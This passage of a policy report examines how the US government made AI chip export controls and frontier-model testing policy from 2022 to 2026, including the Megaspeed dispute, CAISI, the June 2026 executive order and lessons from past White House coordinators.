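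This can take a long time. According to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Sends Critical Technologies Controls IFR to OMB* (2026), the budget office received a BIS rule on emerging technologies in June 2026 that had been on the government's spring 2025 list of planned rules. The law doesn't require such delays, because Congress exempted export controls from the usual duty to publish a proposal and consider comments first. BIS can therefore issue an "interim final rule", which binds companies at once and invites comments afterwards.

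The department drafting a rule it dislikes can weaken it by working slowly, by repeatedly proposing new options, or by writing definitions and exemptions that reduce the rule's coverage. Other departments may lack the engineers to notice the reduced coverage. After publication, the drafting department tells companies what the rule means, processes their licence applications and decides what to enforce.

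The gap that Treasury and the NSC wanted to close came from one of BIS's own interpretations. BIS advised in January 2009, and again in 2014, that a company providing computing power through the cloud was not exporting anything, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, an analysis by the law firm Wiley. A Chinese company that could not buy a restricted chip could therefore rent one in Malaysia.

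The main decisions on AI chips from 2022 to 2026 divided the work in different ways.

| Decision | Who pushed for it | Who drafted it | Who decided | Main problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Controls on AI chips for China, October 2022 | NSC staff | BIS | Biden's White House | A technical gap stayed open for a year |
| Diffusion rule, January 2025 | NSC staff | BIS | Biden's White House | Came too late to survive a new president |
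| Withdrawal of the diffusion rule, May 2025 | Chip companies and some allies | BIS | Trump administration | Change of goal, then a long wait for a replacement |
| H20 sales to China, April to August 2025 | Nvidia, in favour of sales | Commerce, through letters and licences | Trump | Goal changed twice |
| H200 sales to China, December 2025 to January 2026 | Nvidia | BIS | Trump | Change of goal |
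| Remote access rule, November 2026 | Treasury, State, the Pentagon and the trade representative | Treasury and the NSC | Trump, according to officials | Months of failed coordination over an unsettled goal |

### The October 2022 controls

Jake Sullivan, Joe Biden's national security adviser, said in a speech on 16 September 2022 that the United States could no longer settle for staying a couple of generations ahead of its rivals in chips and needed "as large of a lead as possible". Three weeks later BIS restricted sales to China of advanced AI chips and the equipment for making them. BIS issued the rule, but Sullivan's NSC staff had pushed for it, especially Tarun Chhabra, who ran their technology work.

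The first version of the rules covered chips that combined high processing power with fast connections to other chips. Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, slowed the connections on its chips and kept selling them to China. *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) closed this gap a year later. The Bureau of Industry and Security described it as a more effective way to pursue the same security objectives. There is little sign that the departments were fighting over those objectives, so the gap looks like a drafting problem. Nvidia then designed a weaker chip, the H20, to fit within the new limits.

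Of these decisions, the 2022 controls are the best evidence for having the White House direct policy. The NSC staff had a clear aim, and the Commerce Department, which had the legal power, turned it into a rule. But Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo also supported the controls, so the case doesn't show what would have happened if she had resisted.

### The diffusion rule

Biden's officials also worried that China would get chips through other countries, so the Bureau of Industry and Security published its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* on 15 January 2025, five days before Biden left office. It set up worldwide licensing for advanced chips and added a control on certain advanced models' weights, the numbers a model learns in training. JD Supra lists the 18 places that got easier terms, including Japan, Britain, Taiwan and the United States itself. Most other countries faced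 limits on how much computing power they could import.

American chipmakers complained about both the rule's content and how the White House and Commerce had made it. Their trade association, SIA (2025), objected that officials had developed it and sent it to the budget office in Biden's final days in office without formally consulting the industry. Companies did not have to comply with most of it until 15 May, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*. Donald Trump therefore had almost four months to drop the rule before it had much practical effect.

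That May, BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule and would replace it. The new administration withdrew the rule because it had a different goal, which was to have other countries build their AI on American chips. Better coordination under Biden could not have prevented this, although the rule would have been harder to drop if it had been issued early enough for contracts to be built around it.

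The government then failed to carry out its decision. The replacement did not appear, and the old rule stayed in the regulations. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes uncertainty about whether parts of the old rule that restated earlier guidance still applied. BIS did not formally rescind the rule until November 2026, eighteen months after announcing that it would not enforce it.

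### Selling the H20 and the H200

Trump's policy on direct sales to China changed more often. In April 2025 the government told Nvidia it needed a licence to sell its H20 chip there, which stopped the sales. In July, after Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, lobbied Trump in person, the government promised to grant licences. In August Trump said Nvidia would give the government 15 per cent of its revenue from the sales.

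That December Trump went further and agreed to sales of the H200, a much more powerful chip, in return for 25 per cent. Huang had argued that selling China older chips would keep it dependent on American technology and discourage it from developing its own. *Lutnick stalled curbing Nvidia chip sales to China* (Caputo and Curi, 2026) reports that Huang largely persuaded Trump and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick.

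The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) wrote the new policy into its regulations about five weeks after Trump's announcement. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption of refusal with case-by-case review. BIS also required an outside laboratory to test every shipment and asked applicants to list remote users in China and several other countries. So BIS was already considering remote access in January 2026, at least for chips it was licensing.

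The president made these reversals because his own goals changed. A committee could have told him that companies cannot plan around a policy that changes every few months, but he knew what he was deciding. The departments did not obstruct his decision on the H200, since the drafting was quick.

The licences that followed are harder to classify. By 11 May 2026 BIS had approved sales of 879,868 Nvidia H200s and similar AMD chips to companies with Chinese ties, about a quarter of the number the two firms had asked to sell. PBS News' *Bessent says no further restrictions are needed for Nvidia chip exports* (2026) takes these figures from a House committee report. At least 272,000 of the chips were for Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and BYD, which the Pentagon says have ties to the Chinese military.

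The Pentagon reviews licence applications and can appeal decisions it dislikes, but the figures don't show whether it objected. Policy may therefore be less incoherent than it looks when one department names a company as a military risk and another lets it buy chips. An approval also doesn't mean that the chips were sold. Nvidia said its shipments had been limited, and it had stopped them by late November.

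### The remote access rule

The Bureau of Industry and Security released its rule on renting chips, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors*, on 15 November 2026, and it took effect four days later. The rule mainly concerns foreign data centres, but it applies wherever the data centre is. Anyone who exports advanced AI chips, or transfers them within a country, now needs a licence if they know that the chips will go into a data centre supplying a "significant volume" of computing power to certain companies. These are companies with headquarters, or a parent company, in Macau or in a country under an American arms embargo, including China.

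Supply becomes significant above 12 million units of "total processing performance", BIS's measure of computing power. That is the output of roughly 760 Nvidia H100 chips, a small number by frontier AI standards. Morrison Foerster explains that operators can't avoid the limit by spreading the work over several sites, because linked data centres count together. The rule also applies if a data centre takes on such a customer after buying its chips.

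Data centres that already served these customers must obtain a licence within 90 days or "face future export restrictions". BIS will review each application on its merits. It exempted commercial recommender systems, which online shops and social networks use to choose what to show people, because it judged them less of a threat.

The rule also requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS saw a higher risk that buyers would pass them on. Companies with an American parent are exempt if the exporter reports the sale. The rule gives chip factories fewer ways to show that an advanced chip made for some foreign designers is not restricted, and it removes most of the diffusion rule.

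Treasury helped write the rule but gained no formal role in applying it. The commerce secretary can add countries to the five after consulting the secretary of state or the national security adviser. Marco Rubio holds both posts, so the commerce secretary need only consult him. BIS will also handle the licence applications, through the usual process of review and appeal.

### Six months of argument over Megaspeed

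A scandal strongly influenced the timing. Megaspeed, a company based in Singapore, runs advanced chips and rents the computing power to Chinese firms. In 2025 it faced accusations of illegally shipping Nvidia chips into China, which it denied. In May 2026 Trump and other officials received a highly classified memo about Jensen Huang's relationship with Alice Huang, a Megaspeed employee whom American intelligence suspected of being a Chinese agent.

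Six senior sources who had heard the discussions or been briefed on them told Caputo and Curi that Trump approved action against suspected chip diversion in May, in August and again on 5 November. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth and others pressed Lutnick and his undersecretary, Jeffrey Kessler, to carry it out, but nothing happened.

On 5 November Bessent, Hegseth, Rubio and the trade representative, Jamieson Greer, met Lutnick in the White House Situation Room and then took the dispute to Trump. Lutnick warned that the controls would "start a trade war with China". Trump called Elon Musk, who sided with the others, and said, "Let's get it done." Outside the Oval Office, Lutnick reportedly offered to develop options and come back. A Commerce spokesperson denied that Bessent had confronted Lutnick and did not immediately comment on the rest.

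Huang resigned from Nvidia on 12 November, after his affair with Alice Huang became public. The next day, Bessent complained on television that Treasury, State, the Pentagon and the trade representative had wanted Megaspeed on the Entity List for months, "but Commerce has the pen" (Lotz, 2026, *Bessent puts Megaspeed heat on Lutnick*). The remote access rule came out two days later, and Dille (2026) described it in *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole* as the government's first policy response to the scandal.

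BIS then filed a rule on 23 November that added Megaspeed and six other companies to the Entity List. The president already knew about the suspicions, so the main change since May was publicity. Commerce issued a rule and a listing within three weeks of the Oval Office meeting, after the departments had failed to produce them for six months.

Bessent's complaint is easier to accept for the rule than for the listing. According to Bot Mutiny's *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026), Entity List decisions are made by a committee with members from Commerce, State, Defense, Energy and, where appropriate, Treasury. The export regulations let the committee add a company by majority vote, so Treasury, if it took part, could have formed a majority with State and Defense. Commerce could still have slowed the listing, because it chairs the committee and publishes its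 decisions. But public accounts don't show whether anyone called a vote before November. If nobody did, Lutnick's opponents didn't use a power they had.

### Obstruction, caution or indecision

The simplest explanation for the delay is that Commerce obstructed a decision it disliked. Four other departments and offices disagreed with Commerce, which had turned Trump's H200 announcement into a rule in about five weeks. Critics in the administration and Congress accused the department of being too close to Nvidia, according to the New York Times report quoted in Political Wire's *Howard Lutnick Took Softer Line On Nvidia* (2026). Commerce also has the job of promoting American sales, which would push it in the same direction even without improper influence.

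Most of the evidence for this comes from officials on the other side of the argument, and Bessent had personal reasons to dislike Lutnick, who had competed with him to be treasury secretary. BIS's own wording is better evidence, because a department that agreed with a rule would be unlikely to announce that others had written it. Commerce may also have chosen the wording so it could blame Treasury if China retaliated, but that too implies that Commerce did not want the rule.

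If obstruction was the cause, the remedy is to bind the department that drafts the rules. The president could put a decision in writing with a publication deadline, and other departments could have a right to appeal if Commerce misses it. At present they can appeal licence decisions much more easily than they can force Commerce to write a rule. Moving the drafting to Treasury or the NSC staff, as happened in November, also helps, but Commerce must still sign.

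Lutnick's caution may also have been reasonable. In September 2025 BIS extended its restrictions to companies at least half owned by firms on the Entity List. Ten days later China announced sweeping controls on rare earth minerals, and Trump suspended the BIS rule for a year as part of the truce that followed. Officials therefore had good reason to fear more retaliation, especially just before trade talks. But Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution doubted that Beijing would react strongly to the new rule, because influential officials there want China to stop depending on Nvidia anyway.

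There was also some reason for caution about Megaspeed itself. The Justice Department had asked Commerce for the case and was still conducting a criminal investigation in November, according to a New York Times report summarised in EconoTimes' *U.S. Commerce Has Not Added Megaspeed to Trade Blacklist* (2026). Public action against a company can disrupt such an investigation. But there is no report that Lutnick gave this reason, and when BIS finally listed Megaspeed, it cited a risk of diversion without saying that any had occurred.

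If Commerce was being prudent, taking rule-writing away from it would remove a useful check. It would be better to require the department to give the president its objections before he decides, along with an estimate of what retaliation might cost. Lutnick made his argument on 5 November in front of the people who disagreed with him, which was close to the multiple advocacy that Alexander George recommended. Caution explains what Lutnick said then much better than it explains his reported request for more time after Trump had ruled against him.

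That request makes more sense if Trump had not really made up his mind. One official said Lutnick had previously met with Trump privately to change his mind about the limits. If those meetings worked, Lutnick was getting Trump to reverse his decisions, and what Lutnick's rivals called stalling may have been what the president wanted at the time.

Trump's public remarks support this explanation. On 16 November, he told reporters that acting could cause "a blow-up with China" and that he understood "both sides". He said he would make a decision, although BIS had already released the rule the day before. The next day he described the dispute to reporters as "two lines of thought".

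Even the officials who wanted tighter controls described Trump's goal inconsistently. Bessent said Trump had made it "very clear" that China should get no Nvidia chips above the H100 (Catalini and Rugaber, 2026, *Bessent blames Lutnick's Commerce Department for not restricting Nvidia chips to China*). But eleven months earlier, Trump had approved the sale to China of the H200, the H100's more capable successor. Bessent may have misspoken. A week later he said sales of older Nvidia chips needed no further restrictions.

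Indecision therefore explains more of the record than obstruction does, although each probably made the other worse. A president who approves an action three times without settling the argument lets a reluctant department delay, and the delay lets him avoid settling it. Changing who drafts the rules would not solve that problem, but a procedure could at least make him record one decision that everyone sees, which would make it harder to reverse in private.

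### What White House direction achieved

The rule did make one part of the policy more consistent. Before November a Chinese company needed a licence to own a large number of advanced chips but could rent them abroad without one, and now it must apply to BIS for either. John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House Select Committee on the CCP, welcomed the change in the committee's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026), saying that China had exploited such loopholes "for years". Biden's White House had not closed the gap either, because its rule to do so never took effect.

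The government still has not settled how much computing power Chinese companies should have. The H200 policy and the remote access rule can be consistent if the aim is to sell China older chips under licence while denying it access to the newest ones. Bessent seems to accept roughly that aim, and Lutnick might too. But neither rule commits BIS to it, because both leave the outcome to case-by-case review. BIS could apply the same text to allow more sales or fewer, depending on which it wanted.

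White House direction has therefore produced a rule and closed a gap, but not yet produced a coherent policy. The NSC staff achieved more in 2022, when they had a definite goal and a willing department, than in 2026, when they had neither. The difference will soon matter because existing data centres must have their licences by 17 February 2027. If BIS handles these applications as slowly as exporters say it has handled others, it will have to either cut off data centres that applied on time or leave the new rule unenforced.

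## Who judges whether an AI model is dangerous

BIS could define its limit on rented computing power in a unit that anyone can calculate from a chip's specifications. Danger has no comparable unit, so officials rely on testers to assess AI models. The testers choose which abilities to measure, how hard to try to draw them out, and what score should cause alarm. In doing so, they settle much of the question of whether a model is dangerous before any committee meets.

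Suppose officials agree to treat a model as dangerous if it can break into more than half of a set of practice networks. A model that succeeds in 5 per cent of its attempts will look safe if testers allow it one attempt per network. With 14 independent attempts per network, it will get into about 51 per cent of them, and with 20 attempts about 64 per cent. Each result is correct for the number of attempts allowed. Real hackers can try many times, which is a reason to allow more attempts, but somebody has to decide how many. A hacking test also doesn't measure whether a model is good at designing pathogens.

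A limit based on the computing power used in training would leave testers less discretion. Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* explains why such a limit works only as a first screen. Developers can stay just under it, better algorithms can produce more capable models with the same computing power, and cheap further training can add abilities to a finished model.

### From the AI Safety Institute to CAISI

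Before 2026 the Commerce Department did much of the government's testing of frontier models. Its AI Safety Institute, created under President Joe Biden, was part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the government's measurement agency. OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to work with the institute in 2024.

In June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). MeriTalk's *Commerce Dept Ditches Safety in AISI Rebrand* quotes him complaining of censorship and regulation "under the guise of national security". Nextgov/FCW's *Commerce rebrands its AI Safety Institute* (2025) reports that the office would focus more on the potential of commercial AI but still evaluate its safety and vulnerabilities.

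In May 2026, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI agreed to let CAISI test their models. The tests would take place in classified environments, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Commerce AI center will evaluate Google Deepmind, Microsoft and xAI models* (2026). OpenAI and Anthropic renegotiated their agreements to fit Trump's AI plans. Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* reported that every major American frontier lab was participating by then. Commerce said CAISI had completed more than 40 assessments, including some of unreleased models. CAISI has also tested foreign models, including China's DeepSeek V4, according to Horizon.

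CAISI did this with little money. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) puts its budget at $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart receives. Its leadership was also unstable. The administration hired and fired one director within days in April 2026, and his replacement resigned after a few months. The head of NIST has since also served as acting director.

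### The response to Mythos

In April 2026, Anthropic announced Mythos, a model that it said could find and exploit previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser. The company gave access only to selected partners, and OpenAI did much the same with a similar model, GPT-5.5 Cyber. CSIS concluded that the developers, not the government, were setting the pace. The developers were also deciding which banks, utilities and agencies could repair their software first.

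Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Jerome Powell, then chair of the Federal Reserve, called in the heads of the largest banks. Bessent and Vice President JD Vance also questioned the heads of the big AI companies about security. Treasury was new to the subject, but the NSA had some of the government's best hackers, and its AI Security Center was already helping CAISI with evaluations, according to Horizon.

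Cybersecurity Dive reported that Mythos made the White House rethink its hands-off approach and consider mandatory reviews of all new models. Officials drafted a voluntary process instead, but it moved the main decisions away from Commerce. CAISI had to take down its announcement of the new lab agreements soon after posting it because the White House was still working out its order, a source told Axios (*How Trump's AI strategy is taking shape*, 2026).

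### The halted signing

On 20 May the White House invited the leaders of five AI companies to watch Trump sign the order the next afternoon. It cancelled about three hours before the ceremony, when some of them were already flying to Washington. *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026) explains that David Sacks, by then an outside adviser, had telephoned Trump that morning "unbeknownst to anybody", as one official put it. Sacks reportedly passed on industry fears that voluntary reviews would become licensing and help China catch up. Another source said Trump "just hates regulation".

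Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a think tank, had pointed out that developers once released six models in about three months. At that rate, the draft's 90-day limit could have left testers with six models to review at once, while a 30-day limit would have left them with two. Frazier and Rozenshtein, who supported the order, also doubted that CAISI could handle a 90-day queue. Sacks therefore had a reasonable case against that part of the draft, and he could have made it while officials were still writing.

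Trump signed a revised order twelve days later, with the agencies' testing time cut by two-thirds. Sacks dropped his opposition once the limit was 30 days, according to the Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026). A critic of the order quoted in *Trump signs executive order for AI testing* was surprised by how little else had changed and called it a fairly major win for officials worried about safety. The episode is strong evidence that an outsider could stop an agreed text, but weaker evidence that he controlled the policy.

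### What Trump ordered on 2 June

Trump's order gave Treasury, the NSA and CISA 60 days to develop a classified benchmark of models' cyber abilities, with a threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The NSA director, General Joshua Rudd, makes the decision, though it is slightly unclear whether he decides on each model or only on the threshold. The law firm Arnold & Porter's *New Executive Order Marks a Shift Toward Hands-On AI Oversight* (2026) interprets the order as giving the NSA the final say on which models qualify.

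A developer that volunteers starts by asking the government whether a model under development is covered. If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners". The developer and the government choose these partners together, so that operators of critical systems can prepare before the model spreads.

Just Security's *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State* notes that the 30 days come before release to partners, not before public release as many news reports said. Trump's order leaves open who can be a partner, how long the partners' head start lasts, and what happens if officials still object when the time is up. In an interview in Tews (2026), *Can Cybersecurity Policy Keep Up with AI?*, Frazier pointed out that the order also doesn't say whether these are calendar or business days.

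Early access is useful only if someone then fixes the flaws a model can find. Treasury had 30 days to set up the clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities, which was to coordinate the scanning of software, confirm which flaws were real, decide which to fix first and distribute the patches. Frazier and Rozenshtein could not see why Treasury should run it instead of CISA or NIST, and guessed that the reason was Bessent's large role since Mythos.

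Trump gave Commerce only a consultative role, through the director of NIST. The Federal Register shows that Treasury, the NSA and CISA had to consult the director on the design of the benchmark and the framework. But Rudd does not have to consult NIST before making his determination, and the order does not mention CAISI.

Trump's memorandum NSPM-11 gave the military and intelligence agencies until October to develop standard methods for testing their own AI systems and to start a partnership with frontier labs that would include joint mock attacks. The Department of Energy was to commission an AI "test range". The agencies also had 120 days to change their purchasing rules so they could adopt the most advanced models quickly. The same officials therefore had to both look for dangers in new models and speed up their adoption.

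### Export controls on two models

On 12 June, ten days after Trump signed the order, BIS directed Anthropic to suspend all foreign nationals' access to Mythos 5 and its public version, Fable 5. According to the Brennan Center, another company had apparently warned BIS of a loophole in the models' restrictions on finding software flaws. Both models went offline worldwide for 18 days, according to *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026). Americans lost access too, perhaps because Anthropic had no quick way to check each user's nationality.

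About seven weeks before the classified benchmark was due, Commerce made the most consequential judgement about a model's danger that any agency had made, even though Trump had just limited the department to giving advice. This was consistent with the order, which left Commerce's export powers intact. But two parts of the government could now reach different conclusions about the same model, and only BIS, Commerce's export control bureau, could force a company to comply.

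The Brennan Center called the stated security concerns vague, so outsiders have little basis for judging whether BIS was right. Some suspected that Anthropic's quarrel with the Pentagon had influenced BIS's decision, but the administration's allies denied it.

On 26 June, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners instead of the public. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news" and said the government had requested it. The administration cleared a broad release on 8 July. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the action against Anthropic implicitly threatened other developers, which made the programme voluntary in name only.

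The timing supports that argument, although OpenAI had also restricted GPT-5.5 Cyber before BIS acted against anyone. Whatever its motive, OpenAI waited for permission that the order didn't require. The think tank, which is critical of Trump, accepts that the controls on Mythos may have been legitimate. It mainly objects that Congress set no standards for such decisions and gave companies no clear way to challenge them.

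### Which deadlines the agencies met

The 60 days ran out on 1 August. Two days later a White House official told Axios that the voluntary framework had been ready on time (*White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*, 2026). Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) and Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* reported the same, but they also relied on a White House official, so they don't independently confirm it.

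The White House then decided not to publish the framework. It went over the text with invited companies, including Nvidia, on 4 August, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). The text was still unpublished on 10 September, when CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* appeared, and on 13 October, according to *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026).

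The earlier deadlines are harder to check. The Next Web mentions that the White House launched Gold Eagle, an effort to coordinate AI-powered cyber defence by finding software flaws. This may be Treasury's clearinghouse under another name, but the launch doesn't show that Treasury met its deadline. The Center for American Progress called the framework the last action the order required, which implies the agencies had finished the rest, but it gave no dates.

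| Task | Deadline | Did the agencies meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| Treasury's clearinghouse | 2 July | Unclear; Gold Eagle may be the result |
| CISA's directives on civilian networks | 2 July | Unclear |
| Budget office's review of grants | 2 July | Unclear |
| Voluntary framework | 1 August | Yes, according to a White House official |
| Classified benchmark | 1 August | Unclear |
| More hiring of cyber specialists | 1 August | Unclear |
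| NSPM-11's lab partnership and testing methods | October | Unclear |

Finishing the framework on time would be an achievement, since Frazier noted in July that agencies had missed deadlines in earlier AI orders. But the deadline puts little pressure on anyone, because only the White House can verify whether it was met.

### Commerce keeps the tests but loses control

CAISI seemed to be losing its role during the summer. Officials told it to stop publishing its model reviews while they carried out the order, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. In August the NSA's deputy director said the agency wanted access to "all" models (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*).

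Yet by the autumn Commerce was managing voluntary reviews of the leading labs' models, according to Curi's reporting. This work probably never left Commerce. Semafor had expected the new framework to mirror the evaluations already under way, and the labs' agreements were with Commerce's CAISI. The NSA may decide which models are covered while CAISI does much of the testing, but the White House has not released the document that would explain this arrangement.

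On 29 September Trump ordered the executive branch to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", as the Commerce Department's *Super Intelligence* page explains. CAISI became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), although most people still know it as CAISI. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* describes it as industry's "primary point of contact" in the government for testing. In October Scale AI published a test of chemistry risks from a partnership with the office, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026). Commerce was thus working on dangers that the classified cyber benchmark doesn't cover.

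However, control of the office was moving to the White House. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relays a report that three senior CAISI officials would start answering to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. Six months earlier, Lutnick had invited both men to co-manage the office. A White House official attributed the move to coordination problems with Commerce. In November, two former officials told the Associated Press, in the story ABC News carried, that the White House had recently asked CAISI's officials to report to it informally.

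Critics of the change fear that the White House will mute findings the industry dislikes. Supporters hope the change will bring the office more attention and money. Both could happen, because the more the office matters to the president's staff, the more reason they have to care what it finds.

### The arguments over the order

CSIS objected that Treasury would lead the clearinghouse while the agencies with the most cyber expertise only advised it. This criticism applies less to the benchmark, because the NSA and CISA share the lead on it. CSIS also thought that giving the White House chief of staff a role in the testing provisions put political judgement above technical judgement. But the chief of staff is only consulted, and acts through the national cyber director.

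The Brennan Center doubted that the agencies could do the work. CISA had lost nearly all its senior career officials, and the White House wanted to cut its budget by another $700 million. A political purge had removed much of the NSA's leadership in 2025. The Brennan Center also asked who would decide if testers and a developer still disagreed after 30 days. Export controls partly resolved this, because Commerce could use that separate law to restrict the model.

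In Lawfare, Frazier and Rozenshtein criticized the process, which let a phone call undo weeks of work, but they wanted Trump to sign the order. Without it, they argued, officials would keep getting access to models through private deals with no stable rules, and would improvise under pressure after the first serious attack. They acknowledged that the government's role in choosing trusted partners could let officials favor certain companies, but thought the risk worth taking.

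Another good argument in the order's defence is that Trump could do little more on his own. Just Security, although hostile to the order, points out that the courts would quickly have blocked a compulsory permit system that no law authorised. Arnold & Porter saw the order as an attempt to let the government see new hacking abilities before criminals acquire them. A voluntary programme could achieve that if the few leading labs cooperate, but it would do nothing about a capable developer that stays out.

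Secrecy is easier to defend for the benchmark than for the rules around it. If the NSA published the benchmark's tasks, developers could train models to pass or fail them, and if it published the threshold, they could stay just below it. These reasons don't apply to the confidentiality rules, the steps for applying or the criteria for choosing partners. The White House official who spoke to Axios did not claim that these were classified, and said only that the government need not "broadcast" unclassified material to everyone. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reports critics' concern that officials may be quietly deciding who gets a head start. The Cato Institute (2026) also objected that outsiders learn nothing from a hidden evaluation when a model goes wrong.

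### Where the tests belong

The Energy Department's national laboratories are the main alternative to CAISI and the NSA. According to Horizon, they were the first to host frontier models in classified settings. In mid-2025 Kratsios named the department as one place that could evaluate chemical, biological and nuclear risks.

| | CAISI | NSA | Energy laboratories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expertise | Broad experience of testing models, with a small budget | Hacking and network defence | Nuclear, chemical and biological weapons; supercomputing |
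| Secrecy | Can test in classified settings and publish results | Most work is classified | Both classified and open research |
| Industry trust | Agreements with the leading labs; OpenAI lobbied to keep its role | Weaker, since it is a spy agency inside the Pentagon | Some, from hosting labs' models |
| Accountability | Public reports until the pause in 2026 | Mostly closed oversight | Independent operators working for Energy and other clients |

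The NSA is the obvious choice to judge a model's hacking ability, but it has a stake in the result. It spies on foreign computer networks, so it may want to keep some of the flaws a model finds secret instead of having them fixed. It is also part of the Pentagon, whose secretary, Pete Hegseth, has declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk, so Anthropic has to trust one of his subordinates to judge its next model fairly. OpenAI and others in the industry argued that a civilian agency should run the evaluations.

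Civilian agencies have conflicts of interest too. CAISI belongs to a department that promotes American technology, and it depends on AI companies for access, much as ACDA depended on the Pentagon for information. The Energy Department's laboratories depend less on AI for their reputation, but the department wants frontier models for its own flagship research programme and could be reluctant to offend the companies that supply them.

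Since none of these bodies has all the expertise, it makes sense to divide the tests by subject. The NSA could test models for hacking ability and the Energy laboratories could test them on weapons-related science, while CAISI deals with the companies and publishes what it safely can. This would take some of the labs' time and require the three bodies to share results, which export licensing officials have found difficult even with a common procedure.

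Separating the measurement from the decision would also help. Testers could report how a model performs in 1, 14 and 20 attempts, and a named official could then set the limit and give written reasons. If BIS had needed such a report before it acted on 12 June, a second team could have checked the other company's warning by trying the loophole.

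## What powers a White House coordinator needs

CAISI, the NSA and the Energy laboratories answer to three different secretaries, so if they divided up the testing of AI models, someone would still have to make them share results. Presidents usually give this kind of job to a White House coordinator, or "czar". White House aides generally can't sign rules or grant licences, so a coordinator has to persuade department heads to use their own powers in ways they might not have chosen.

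### What makes a department give way

A cabinet secretary who expects the president to side with the coordinator will usually give in without arguing. The coordinator's access to the president is therefore valuable even if seldom used. It loses most of its value once secretaries learn that they can see the president privately and get a decision reversed.

Influence over budgets gives the coordinator bargaining power with departments. The Office of Management and Budget assembles the president's annual budget request to Congress, and a coordinator who reviews the departments' plans beforehand can help or delay a programme. A coordinator also needs staff who know the subject, because otherwise only the people who wrote a department's draft can judge it.

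Whoever controls the meetings and papers decides which officials hear about a dispute and which options reach the president. Requiring agencies to report their progress makes delays visible. Commerce took six months to act on Megaspeed, and there is no public account of anyone requiring a written explanation.

### Tom Ridge's fifteen months

George W. Bush created the Office of Homeland Security by executive order in October 2001 and chose Tom Ridge, who had just resigned as governor of Pennsylvania, to run it. Ridge had most of these powers. He was a friend of the president, worked in the West Wing, and ran a new council of cabinet secretaries with its own committees. The order also required him to certify to the budget director how much money homeland security programmes needed.

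Ridge did well where departments agreed or where there was enough money for everyone. In December 2001 he signed a plan with Canada to speed up safe traffic across the border. The next budget request nearly doubled homeland security spending, to about $38 billion, which hardly tested his power to certify budgets.

Ridge failed when he asked departments to give something up. That same winter, he proposed merging several border agencies from Justice, Treasury and other departments. Their secretaries objected, and Bush did not overrule them. Congress was also unhappy because Ridge, as a presidential adviser, declined to testify about the money he was helping to allocate.

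In the spring of 2002, a few White House aides secretly designed a Department of Homeland Security that went much further than Ridge's plan. The affected cabinet secretaries learned of it shortly before Bush announced it in June. Ridge's formal powers had changed little since the winter, and the main difference was that Bush had now decided to reorganize.

### The drug office's certificate

Congress created the Office of National Drug Control Policy in 1988 to coordinate dozens of agencies. Its director must state in writing whether each agency's drug budget is large enough to carry out the national strategy. The director can't move the money but can embarrass a department whose budget is too small.

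Barry McCaffrey, a retired general who ran the office under Bill Clinton, used this power against the Pentagon in 1997. He refused to certify its drug budget and asked for another $141 million. The Pentagon added part of the money. This is unusually good evidence that a coordinator changed a powerful department's budget, although McCaffrey was asking it to spend more on an existing mission, not to give one up.

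The same office also shows how much staff matter. In 1993 Clinton gave its director a seat in the cabinet but cut the office from 146 people to 25, so the director lost most of the people who could review the agencies' budgets. McCaffrey insisted on rebuilding the staff when he took over in 1996.

Budget certification would be harder to apply to AI. CAISI's $10 million is easy to find, but the NSA's spending on model testing is mixed with other work, much of it classified. Officials would first have to agree on what counts as AI security spending. Many AI disputes are also not mainly about money. Bessent and Lutnick were arguing over whether to issue a rule that cost very little.

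### The national cyber director

Congress could draw on the experience of the Office of National Drug Control Policy when it created the Office of the National Cyber Director (ONCD) in January 2021. The law requires Senate confirmation for the director, who reviews agencies' cyber budgets and tells agency heads whether the budgets fit national strategy. It allows a staff of up to 75. But it preserves every department's existing authority, so the director can't order CISA or the NSA to do anything.

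The first national cyber director, Chris Inglis, took office in mid-2021, but Congress did not give his office its main funding until that November. Congress had also left existing mandates in place, so Inglis had a rival in Anne Neuberger, the NSC's deputy national security adviser for cyber, who was already in her post and closer to the daily decisions.
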